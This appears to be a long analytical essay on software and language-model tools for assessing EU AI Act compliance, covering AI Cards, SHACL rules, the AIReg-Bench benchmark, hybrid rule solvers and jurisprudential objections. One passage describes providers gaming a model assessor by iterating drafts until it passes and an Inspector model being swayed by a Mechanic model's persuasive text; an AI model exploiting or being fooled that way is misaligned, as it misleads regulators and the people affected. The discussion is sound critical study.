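Golpayegani repeated the exercise on five versions of the text, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final Act of July 2024. The list changed considerably, but the same five questions were still enough to distinguish its entries. This is fair evidence that the scheme can cope with amendments to Annex III. The scheme is harder to apply to the rest of the Act. For the prohibited practices, Golpayegani dropped the question about the deployer and added questions about the data, the place of use,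 the consequence and the impact. Toys and medical devices, two of the product groups in Annex I, required a further question about the form the AI takes, such as a safety component.

The answers can then go into rules. The last column below follows Golpayegani's rule for point 6(e) of Annex III, on profiling in criminal investigations. The recruitment column is a similar illustration based on the wording of point 4(a), which covers recruiting or selecting people and mentions filtering applications.

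| Question | The CV sorter | Recruitment, point 4(a) | Police profiling, point 6(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Employment | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Filtering job applications | Recruiting or selecting people | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes |
| Capability | Profiling | Any | Profiling |
| Deployer | A bank | Any | A law enforcement authority, its agent or a supporting EU body |
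| Subject | Job applicants | People | People |

A system has to match an entry on all five questions. The CV sorter matches the recruitment entry but fails the police entry on domain, purpose and deployer, so the program reports that the sorter is probably high-risk under point 4(a).

This is a verdict, which is slightly at odds with leaving verdicts to people, but it concerns only which rules apply and leaves much of that question open. Golpayegani's rules leave out the exemption in Article 6(3), the products in Annex I and the prohibitions. If the CV sorter also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the program would still report a high-risk system, although the Act might ban it. The program matches the CV sorter to point 4(a) but doesn't assess whether the training data are good enough or whether anyone can overrule the ranking.

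The match also depends on a correct description, as Golpayegani acknowledges. A provider that described the purpose as "organising applicant records" would get a different result for the same software. A free web tool that applies the rules lets users pick their answers from lists, which prevents spelling mistakes but doesn't stop users from picking answers that make a system look better than it is.

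### A rule that a second purpose can defeat

Golpayegani wrote the rules in the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard for checking whether data meet a set of conditions, called a shape. A SHACL program gives details of its result only when the data fail, so each shape requires that the system *not* have all five features. A system that has all five fails, and the resulting report identifies the entry in Annex III.

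The published rule for point 6(e) has a weakness because SHACL counts a condition such as "the purpose is investigating crimes" as met only when every recorded purpose fits. Suppose a police force uses one profiling system both to investigate crimes and to train recruits. Training does not fit, so the condition fails and the rule does not flag the system. A provider could therefore escape the rule by adding a harmless purpose to the description. If nobody has recorded a purpose, SHACL counts the condition as met because no value breaks it.

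An encoder can instead require at least one matching purpose. The police system would then be high-risk whatever else it did. But a system with no recorded purpose would no longer be classed as high-risk, so the encoder would need a second shape to check that the field is filled in. Golpayegani tested each rule on two invented systems, one that should match and one that should not, which is too few to expose this kind of problem.

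SHACL is best at checking that fields are filled in. One of Golpayegani's examples requires every AI system in a catalogue to have at least one provider. Other shapes can require that a release-date field contain a date, or that a number not fall below a minimum. A minimum-value shape would have flagged the 90-day log retention period in the payment agent's policy card if the agent's system had been high-risk and subject to the six-month rule. These checks cannot establish that the named provider exists or that anyone keeps the logs.

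### What AI Cards add

Technical documentation is long and often confidential, so a provider will hesitate to send it to a customer. AI Cards are short summaries that providers could share instead. Each card has a visual version for people and a machine-readable version that uses AIRO and VAIR. The card's nine sections cover general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certificates.

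The section on human involvement is more precise than most company documents on the subject. It records whether the people affected know an AI system is in use, and whether they can opt in or out, challenge the output, correct it or have it reversed. For the CV sorter, a card might show that applicants can challenge a rejection but cannot opt out. The list of planned changes is also useful because the Act can exempt such changes from reassessment.

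Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate the format on Proctify, an invented system that watches students through their webcams during online exams and alerts a supervisor to suspicious behaviour. Its provider has found that the system may be less accurate for students with darker skin and may raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses. Supervisors may also trust the alarms too readily. The visual card only summarises the likelihood and severity of such risks and the types of measures against them. The machine-readable version can hold the details, so a provider could publish the card but restrict access to the machine-readable version.

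A card does not replace the technical documentation. Golpayegani states that AIRO and VAIR cover only part of what Annex IV requires. They cannot describe activities over time, such as how a provider monitors a system after sale. The detailed analysis of Annex IV behind the cards follows the Commission's 2021 proposal. Golpayegani compared it with the final text and found it would need few changes.

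### Stating permitted uses

A description of a system can include what its provider allows customers to do with it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a web standard for such statements. It expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties, each with conditions. Golpayegani extended it with terms for AI systems, and the offer for Proctify looks roughly like this in plain words:

```
PERMISSION    deploy Proctify
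IF            domain is education, and
              purpose is detecting prohibited behaviour in tests, and
              subjects are students
DUTY          train the users not to over-rely on the output
```

A school can issue a request in the same format, and a program can compare it with several providers' offers. If the school and a provider agree, the agreement records who promised what, which may help an authority assign blame after an accident. However, ODRL does not enforce the terms, so if a school broke them by using Proctify to monitor teachers, the software would keep running.

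Even this simple format required a decision about whether a condition covers narrower terms, such as whether an offer that permits use in education also permits use in vocational training. Golpayegani found ODRL's specification unclear on this point. Two companies whose programs made different assumptions could sign the same machine-readable agreement and disagree about what it allowed. The extension therefore adds its own comparison, which does cover narrower terms.

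### Combining facts from several suppliers

In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) begin with the same supply chains but use software to reach the verdict. (Two of them, Marino and Lane, later proposed the Inspector and the Mechanic.) The dataset supplier fills in a data card, the model supplier a model card, and the provider a project card about the whole system. Each card lists attributes with simple values, such as yes, no or a number. The suppliers can work at different times and don't need to speak to the provider.

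A program then combines the cards using if-then rules. Some attributes on the project card, such as whether the project is a high-risk system or a general-purpose AI model, determine which requirements apply. The program searches all the cards for the relevant attributes and predicts whether the whole project complies.

Suppose the CV-sorting firm uses two datasets, and the card for one of them shows that nobody has examined it for bias. The project card marks the system as high-risk, so Article 10 applies and the program should predict a violation. The same dataset would not cause this problem in a spam filter, which is not high-risk. The firm can swap in another dataset's card and run the program again before it buys anything. This helps developers choosing among hundreds of datasets, who would otherwise have to wait for a lawyer.

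A drawback is that suppliers have to reduce their judgement to a yes or no. Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. A supplier of French CVs may honestly answer "yes" without knowing that a Polish bank will use the resulting system. The data card's field for the intended purpose should expose some of these mismatches, but the answer is valid only for the purpose the supplier had in mind.

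Marino and colleagues object that AI Cards and similar formats offer no comprehensive way to turn their contents into a compliance analysis. If people should give the verdict, this is not a defect. A reviewer could read the three types of card without running the program, see the supplier's "yes" and ask which applicants it covers. Marino and colleagues themselves hope that automation will leave firms more time for the subtle issues that automation may miss.

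### Evaluations and users

There is little evidence that this approach helps. Golpayegani checked that AIRO and VAIR contain the terms needed for their intended tasks, are logically consistent and follow good practice for publishing ontologies. Besides Proctify, Golpayegani used them to describe two real systems: Uber's facial recognition check for drivers and VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. These tests show that AIRO and VAIR can describe such systems, but not that they serve the purpose of a shared vocabulary, which is for two people describing the same system to choose the same terms.

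A survey also gathered opinions on AI Cards from 50 people: 23 students, 18 members of the Irish research centre that hosted the work, and nine people from industry, policy or standardisation. Most (86%) found the visual card useful for conveying key information. The cards scored about 63 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which Golpayegani considers fairly good, although usability researchers usually treat 68 as average. Participants gave their opinions on an example, and the study did not test how easily people could fill in a card or whether a card helped anyone find a fault in a system.

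Marino and colleagues published their templates and program but left tests of accuracy, speed and cost to future work. They hoped suppliers would post the cards on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, but reported no users.

Up to August 2024, Golpayegani recorded uptake mainly among researchers. Several teams had reused the five questions, for example in an impact assessment template and a prototype quality management tool. The closest thing to adoption by a standards body came from a community group of W3C, the web standards organisation, which added concepts from AIRO and VAIR to its Data Privacy Vocabulary through Golpayegani's own contributions. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre helped design AI Cards, but they gave their personal views, not the Commission's. None of these uses involved a regulator enforcing the Act with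 the tools or a company relying on them to comply.

One reason is that the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Another is that a vocabulary is of little use until others adopt it, and no official body had taken on choosing one. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the Commission's draft request for standards included none on documenting data, models or AI systems. The best chance of getting a shared vocabulary adopted may be the EU database of high-risk systems, which the Act requires to be machine-readable. Golpayegani designed a catalogue format for it. If the Commission chose a format, every provider that had to register would use it, whatever its merits.

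Unlike most standards, an open vocabulary would also be free for anyone to read. Lewis and colleagues, including Golpayegani, note that standards bodies depend on charging for access. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and international standards bodies have gone to court in response.

### Complete descriptions of bad systems

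The obvious objection is that a complete, well-formed card can still be false, or can accurately describe an unlawful system. VioGén shows that a safeguard can also fail even when every field is true. Police officers could raise the system's risk score if they thought it understated the danger to a victim. A card could truthfully have recorded this as human oversight, and a query for oversight measures would have returned "yes". But according to an external audit that Golpayegani cites, officers mostly accepted the score despite warning signs, and a victim whose score was too low might not get the protection she needed.

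Supporters can reply that a card is meant to describe a system and leave the verdict to people. If a system is unlawful, an authority would want to see an accurate card for it. Even a false card makes specific claims that can be checked. If the CV-sorting firm states that it tested its software on applicants over 50, an authority can demand the results, whereas nobody can refute a promise to take fairness seriously. The Act also provides for fines when companies give authorities incorrect information in reply to a request. In the VioGén case, an inspector would have learned from the card which safeguard to look at, and could then have asked how often officers changed the score.

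This reply is convincing as long as there is an inspector. Micklitz and Sartor's account of understaffed authorities suggests that there often won't be one, and a busy official may come to treat a complete card as a pass. The design of AI Cards makes this too easy. The last section of each card lists the regulations the system complies with, so the provider's own verdict appears in the same format as facts such as the version number.

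## The case for language models as compliance assessors

A busy official would have less reason to treat a complete card as a pass if software could read the documentation behind it and judge whether the system meets the requirements. Supporters of language models as assessors think the models can now do this. A lawyer who assesses a CV sorter under Article 10 reads the article and the provider's account of what it did with its data, then decides whether that was good enough, without being given a threshold for "sufficiently representative". A language model has learned from an enormous amount of legal text, so perhaps it can apply the article to the same facts in much the same way.

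If a language model can assess compliance, nobody has to encode the standard first. Vague terms can stay as legislators wrote them, and when the Act changes, the user gives the model the new text. The model can assess each new version of a system as it appears and give reasons that the provider can dispute. Lawyers who know the Act are also hard to find. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the main test of this idea, found so few specialists willing and able to score documents that it accepted people with more general legal training.

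### How AIReg-Bench works

Companies publish almost no technical documentation, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, write excerpts of it. The model first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, grading students, monitoring exams, hiring, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. It then devised subtle ways for each system to violate Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. Finally, it wrote the part of the technical documentation that deals with that article, under instructions to present the facts without commenting on compliance. Marino and colleagues produced 120 excerpts this way, 15 for each use, and steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

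Six people with legal training scored the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and one student. Three of the six assessed each excerpt, with about 20 minutes to read it and score it from 1 (a very low probability of compliance) to 5 (a very high one). Ten language models then received the same excerpts, system descriptions and articles, with nearly the same instructions. Unlike the people, they could not look anything up.

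One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, an invented system that predicts traffic hazards. Outlying districts have about 35% of the area's roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports in the training data, and the system underestimates the danger there. The provider only partly corrected this and put a warning in the system's documentation. The three annotators gave the excerpt scores of 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave it a 3. Its explanation, much like the annotators', was that the provider had identified and documented the gap but had not closed it. A software test could have produced a verdict only if someone had first set a limit on acceptable under-representation.

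### How closely the models matched the lawyers

Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. Their main measure is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance):

```
kappa = 1 - (weighted disagreement observed
             / weighted disagreement expected by chance)
```

The weights grow with the square of the distance, so a score two points off counts four times as much as a score one point off. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863, so its weighted disagreement with the median was about 14% of the level expected by chance.

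| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
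| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts, which is impressive for a model with no special training for the task, but the measure is somewhat forgiving. Most but not all of the excerpts contain a planted violation, so a model can get a high kappa by noticing whether there is a flaw, even if it judges severity poorly.

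The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Marino and Lane rank undeserved passes as the worst mistake an assessor can make, and o3 mini erred towards leniency, scoring more than half the excerpts higher than the experts did and almost none lower. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but also less accurate. Its average excess over the experts' scores fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, while its average error rose from 0.56 points to 0.64.

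### What the median hides

The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.651. Researchers often want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored consistently low and one who scored consistently high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Disagreement was widest on Article 10 (data) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

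In *AIReg-Bench*, three expert annotators gave one Article 9 excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark compares models with the median score, which is 5, so an answer of 5 counts as perfect agreement and an answer of 1 as the largest possible error. If the annotator who gave the 1 had spotted a serious flaw that the other two missed, the benchmark would penalise a model for spotting it too.

The best model's agreement with the lawyers (0.863) is not directly comparable to the lawyers' agreement with each other (0.651), because the model was compared with their median score. The median cancels out much of the harshness of one annotator and the leniency of another, so it is easier to match than any one person's scores. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on 60 items, leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model's scores were at least as close to the remaining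 annotators' scores as the omitted annotator's had been. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

Supporters can fairly reply that no assessor could agree with all three lawyers when they disagree with each other. The best 2025 model was about as good as one more annotator from this group. Whether that is good enough depends on how much one trusts an opinion that a single law graduate formed in 20 minutes.

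### Tests with newer models

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No one seems to have published AIReg-Bench results for 2026 models yet, or a comparable test on real technical documentation. The closest recent evidence is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which tested eight systems on 110 open-ended questions about the Act. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every item on an expert's checklist. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with web search gave fully correct answers to 89% of the questions, and to 85% after a long preceding conversation and a complaint that its answer might contain hallucinations. Only two of the five assistants that companies and a university lab had built for such questions did better overall than gpt-5.5.

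Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One question was whether a system that merely structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The checklist required a clear no, and answers were marked wrong in 45 of 48 judgements, typically because they said "not necessarily". That looks like the better answer, since the exemption for such systems does not cover those that profile people. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the question writer's preference. Other errors were real, such as leaving out data protection law when explaining when a provider may use sensitive data to detect bias. Knowing what the Act requires is also easier than judging whether a particular system complies.

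The results on classifying systems are weaker. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 short scenarios in four risk categories, then gave a mid-sized model the relevant articles and asked it to sort them. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of systems placed in a category that belong there with the share of systems belonging there that the model found. The scores were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. The model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems, so firms relying on it would often prepare for duties they did not have.

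The labels are part of the problem. Each label is just the category that the model was told to aim for when it wrote the scenario, and Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the dataset. They also base the limited-risk category partly on Article 10, which applies only to high-risk systems.

*AIReg-Bench* relies on people for its reference scores, while Virgolin and colleagues used another language model, gpt-5.4, as the grader. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports much poorer results on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 on the written judgment and Claude scored 30, and when a language model graded the work, its marks diverged substantially from the human examiners'. The Polish test used older models, which may explain part of the difference.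 The tasks also differed, because the grader in the AI Act test only had to check a few yes-or-no criteria that an expert had written for each question. Models may therefore judge best when someone has already spelled out the standard, even though they were meant to save people that work.

### Documentation that admits its faults

The most serious weakness of AIReg-Bench is that the model writing its documents was instructed not to include violations that consist of lies or missing details in the documentation. As a result, the SafeRoute excerpt openly states that its data under-represent low-income neighbourhoods and that the correction did not fully work. A real provider with that problem might say only that the data cover 25 urban districts. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a fault that the provider has disclosed, but it does not measure how often a model would notice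 that something was missing.

The simpler complaint, that the documents are artificial, has reasonable answers. About three quarters of the annotators' plausibility scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. An OpenAI model wrote the documents and a Google model assessed them best, so a model's preference for its own style cannot explain the top result. Marino and colleagues also invite companies to donate real documentation, with names removed. Missing facts are harder to deal with because an assessor has to ask for them. In interviews, compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that real assessments are long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the benchmark allows one reading and one answer.

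Providers may also manipulate their documentation to get a better result, a risk that Marino and colleagues warn of but do not test. A firm with access to the same model could have it score successive drafts and submit the first one to get a 5. The loop of Inspector and Mechanic could have the same effect without anyone intending it, since the Inspector could accept a persuasive paragraph from the Mechanic as readily as better data.

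Keeping the choice of model secret, or using several models, would help an authority less than it seems, because the models' ratings agree closely. Kappa was 0.84 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and 0.92 between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini. Wording that gets a favourable rating from one model may well get one from another. Human assessors receive polished documents too, and for both humans and models the sounder remedy is to compare the documents with the system itself.

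### Verdicts that change, and verdicts that do not

A provider would rightly object if the same file passed one assessment and failed the next. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) posed 500 hard questions from real cases to leading models of 2024, asking which party should win. The models sometimes chose a different winner when asked the same question again, even with their randomness set to the minimum.

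This problem has shrunk. In Virgolin and colleagues' test, repeating the grading three times changed the overall scores for answer correctness by less than 1%. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason, gave fairly stable answers when questions about ordinary meaning were reworded, although its answers still matched people's judgements poorly. A user can also run an assessment several times and send the cases with mixed results to a person. *AIReg-Bench* does not report how much its models' scores vary between runs.

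A model can also give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on invented rules for certifying spacecraft crews, which included exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. They ran each of the seven failures ten more times, and it was wrong all 70 times. In April, a model with the same name got 67 right, though no version change had been announced. An authority that had tested the model in March would have been using a different assessor a month later without knowing it.

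An assessor can also be too stable. If its verdict stays the same when the rule is deleted, the rule may have had little influence on it. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models, most of them small, on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The four general-purpose models got 90% to 92% of the cases right. Across all five, deleting the rule changed only 5% of the verdicts, reversing its obligations changed 7%, and replacing it with a rule from another field changed 8%.

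In many cases, the models could probably infer the answer from the facts alone. Where deleting the rule made a correct verdict wrong, replacing the rule changed the verdict in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment also cut every rule off after 300 characters, and Article 10 is many times longer than that, so the decisive clause may sometimes have been missing even before the rule was deleted.

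The finding matters for the AI Act because the Act has just changed. In AIReg-Bench, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when it received only the article's number instead of its text. The text clearly helped, but the model could do much of the assessment using what it had learned in training. A model trained before July 2026 learned the old definition of a safety component and might keep applying it even with the new one in the prompt, whereas an encoded rule uses only the definition written into it. Sadhu and colleagues suggest running their deletion and replacement checks before using a model as an assessor, which takes little work because the checks don't require correct answers for comparison.

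### Models for the facts, rules for the verdict

The Polish exam results suggest a division of labour. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal information such as dates and parties, while the models' accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. At Aethis, their company, Simpson and colleagues have built a hybrid of the kind that Micklitz and Sartor proposed. A language model drafts formal rules from the legal text, and experts can review and test them. For each case, a model then extracts the facts that the rules need, and a solver applies the rules. The same facts always lead to the same verdict, even if the model changes.

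They tested the hybrid on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of mostly American legal problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts. For comparison, Sonnet 4.6 and other models answered the same questions without the solver:

| Tasks | Cases | Hybrid correct | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen for their multi-part rules | 99 | 96 | 75 | 88 |
| Six chosen at random | 850 | 804 | 796 | 791 |
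| All nine | 949 | 900 | 871 | 879 |

GPT-5.4 alone got only 595, but Simpson and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the format of the prompts. The hybrid was significantly better overall, but its advantage over Sonnet came mostly from the three tasks that suited the hybrid. One of these concerns hearsay, where a statement has to meet several conditions at once. On the random tasks, which mostly involve classifying a single clause or post, the gain was about one percentage point.

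Even these gains may be somewhat overstated. Simpson and colleagues refined the hybrid's guidance on a separate set of cases, while the models working alone got LegalBench's standard prompts. For the three chosen tasks, they set the test cases apart only afterwards. The company's interest in the result is another reason to replicate it. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) offers some independent support for the general approach. In its system, one model extracts facts and statutes for the prosecution and another for the defence, a solver checks both, and a third model writes the judgment. The system also beat language models working alone on legal benchmarks.

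None of these tests involved the AI Act. A hybrid should suit the question of whether a system is high-risk, which involves the kind of nested exceptions that Opus 4.6 got wrong. For the CV layout tool, a model would establish from the documentation whether the tool profiles applicants, and the rules would then determine whether it is high-risk. SafeRoute is a harder case. A model could extract the 12% and the 35%, but the rule depends on whether the data are sufficiently representative. If the model supplies that as a "fact", the model is making the legal judgement, not the solver.

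A hybrid at least makes that judgement visible as a separate entry. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which draws on ten interviews and a survey of 15 people, reports that practitioners were cautiously open to language-model tools for AI Act work, provided that the tools showed their sources and people stayed in charge. A hybrid would suit them because a reviewer could compare each extracted fact with its source passage and overrule the ones that are really opinions.

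## The objection that the Act's standards need judgement

Anyone who enters "sufficiently representative: yes" into a compliance program has made a legal decision. Sceptics of encoding think that most of the important decisions under the AI Act require this kind of judgement. They accept that software can compare 0.77 with 0.89, but they argue that someone must first decide what to measure and how much is enough, and that these choices are the law's real content. They think encoding leads people to make these choices early and out of sight, often without the authority to make them.

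### Vehicles in the park

The objection is much older than the Act. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He argued that deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, because someone must first decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle.

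Hart also described something very like a bad encoding. A lazy judge might think of a standard case, the car, and turn some of its features into a definition:

```
VEHICLE if    normally used on land, and
              able to carry a person, and
              able to propel itself
```

This definition bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles, whatever the consequences for people in the park. It is consistent, and a program could apply it without error. Hart thought a judge who decided cases without considering such consequences might as well toss a coin.

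In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of legal rules "open texture". The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who thought that all natural language has it, as Thornton explains in *Closing In on Open Texture*. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word can be precise for every case anyone has met and become unclear when a new one turns up. "Training data" was clear enough while systems learned from a fixed dataset and then stopped, but it is less clear for an agent that keeps notes on past applicants and rereads them before ranking the next one. According to Bix (1991), Hart saw an advantage in open texture because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and open words leave room to deal with the ones they missed.

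Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought Hart had conceded too little. In Fuller's counterexample, retold in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), a group of patriots wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose, even in cases that look clear.

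Fuller's point is a bigger problem for encoders than Hart's. On Hart's view, a program can decide the core cases and send the rest to a person. But the truck has every feature of a core case, so if Fuller was right, the program can't reliably identify which cases to send. The toy rule on log retention has the same problem. If a firm deleted month-old logs because a court ordered it to erase unlawfully collected data, the program would classify the deletion as an ordinary breach.

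Hart, whom some sceptics cite, was himself arguing against the legal realists, as Schauer explains. He thought they had exaggerated the law's uncertainty by studying difficult appeals. Most applications of most rules are easy. Even "appropriate" has a core of clear cases, since a CV sorter that performs no better than chance is not appropriately accurate on anyone's view.

### Law that fixes its meaning in advance

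In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) treats the objection as one about power as well as meaning. When legislators write a rule in words, other people interpret and apply it, and an independent court makes the final decision on what it means. Hildebrandt argues that code combines writing, interpreting, applying and ruling on the rule in a single step. Whoever sets a threshold in the code has already interpreted the rule for every future case.

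Hildebrandt calls this "freezing the future". Programmers can add exceptions for new circumstances, but the list never ends and always lags behind events, whereas a court can apply "reasonable" to something nobody had imagined when legislators chose the word. On this view, open wording is a strength of written law. People can trust the law partly because they can dispute an official's reading of it before a court, which then settles the dispute. A court also has to balance certainty against justice and the law's policy goals, which a program that always put certainty first would not do. COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, describes legal protection as needing "judgement rather than calculation".

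Among tools for the AI Act, Hildebrandt's argument is much stronger against automated fines than against a firm's internal tests. Her main examples are programs that act on people directly, such as a benefits system that stops payments to anyone it flags as a probable fraudster, whereas the release gate at the CV-sorting firm only checks a system before release. If the gate passes a bad system, an authority can still find the system unlawful, and a court can disagree with both. Hildebrandt accepts that the output of code remains open to challenge as long as courts can review it, though she expects a lot more litigation. Her argument against internal tests becomes stronger if a harmonised standard adopts the firm's test threshold, because a challenger then has to overcome the presumption of conformity.

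One of COHUBICOL's open questions is awkward for its own side, because legal texts and code both take expertise to understand, and therefore to contest. A rejected job applicant is probably no better able to argue about Article 15 than about a Rego rule. Code has an extra problem if a company keeps it secret, since people then discover the rule only when it affects them.

### Accuracy, bias and acceptable risk

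Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A CV sorter that rejects everyone is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate but useless. The provider therefore needs another measure, such as the share of suitable applicants that the sorter finds, and has to decide how many unsuitable ones it will tolerate on the shortlist. It also has to choose what to compare the sorter with, since a sorter might beat the average recruiter but do worse than a rival product. The declared floor and tolerated loss in Governance-as-Code come only after all these choices.

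Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases" that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. To check for these, a program needs a list of groups to compare. Sex and age are obvious choices, but a CV sorter might also disadvantage people with career breaks, or older women without disadvantaging older people or women in general. Six attributes with two values each make 64 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 CVs has only about 16 per combination. The provider can't test everything, so it has to decide which biases are likely enough to matter.

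Article 9 is the hardest of the three to defend. It requires the provider to reduce risks until the provider judges the remaining ("residual") risk acceptable. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, object that the provider makes this judgement while other people bear the risk and might well judge it differently. Safety engineers often keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This test works tolerably well for a guard on a machine, where one can compare the money spent with the injuries prevented. To apply it to a CV sorter, someone has to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent an unfair rejection.

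Smuha and Yeung also find an ambiguity in Article 9 that choosing a numerical threshold would not resolve. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This could mean that a provider may ignore any risk it can't reduce, or that a system with an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce must stay off the market. Two people encoding the article could both follow the text carefully and still disagree about whether the most dangerous systems are allowed on the market.

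They also doubt that numerical standards can ever capture fundamental rights, which they see as political constructs that depend on context, unlike a chemical's toxicity. This seems too strong, because courts use statistics as evidence in discrimination cases. But the statistics can't show whether an employer had a good enough reason for the difference between groups.

### Two fairness measures with opposite verdicts

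Even a provider that has chosen its groups must choose how to compare them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. The CV sorter produces these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All applicants on the shortlist | 49 of 100 (49%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

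Equalised odds, a common measure, requires suitable applicants to have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, and likewise for unsuitable applicants. The sorter meets this requirement exactly. Demographic parity, another measure, requires the same share of each group to reach the shortlist. Under a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, a ratio between the shares below four fifths is a warning sign. The sorter fails this test because 36 divided by 49 is 0.73.

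Better engineering would not remove the conflict, as a little algebra shows:

```
share shortlisted = t x p + f x (1 - p)

   t = chance that a suitable applicant is shortlisted
   f = chance that an unsuitable applicant is shortlisted
   p = share of the group who are suitable

If t and f are the same for both groups:

gap in shares = (t - f) x (difference in p)
              = (0.75 - 0.10) x (0.60 - 0.40) = 0.13
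```

The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of suitable applicants, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the sorter is no better than a lottery. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) uses fairness as an example of a requirement without a clear ground truth, because no system can satisfy all definitions of fairness at once.

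The better measure depends on where the 60 and the 40 came from. If they come from past recruiters who undervalued women, equalised odds compares the sorter's choices with biased ratings. If they come from a sound test of skills, equal shares would mean treating equally suitable men and women differently. Under EU equality law, an employer may also be able to justify a practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage, and neither measure tests for such a justification. A program can calculate both measures, but someone who knows the data has to choose between them.

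### Testing whether human oversight works

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) breaks this down into four conditions for overseers: enough power over the system, enough information about what it is doing, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Software can easily test whether a stop button works, but it is much harder to test whether a tired recruiter still questions the system's ranking of applicants.

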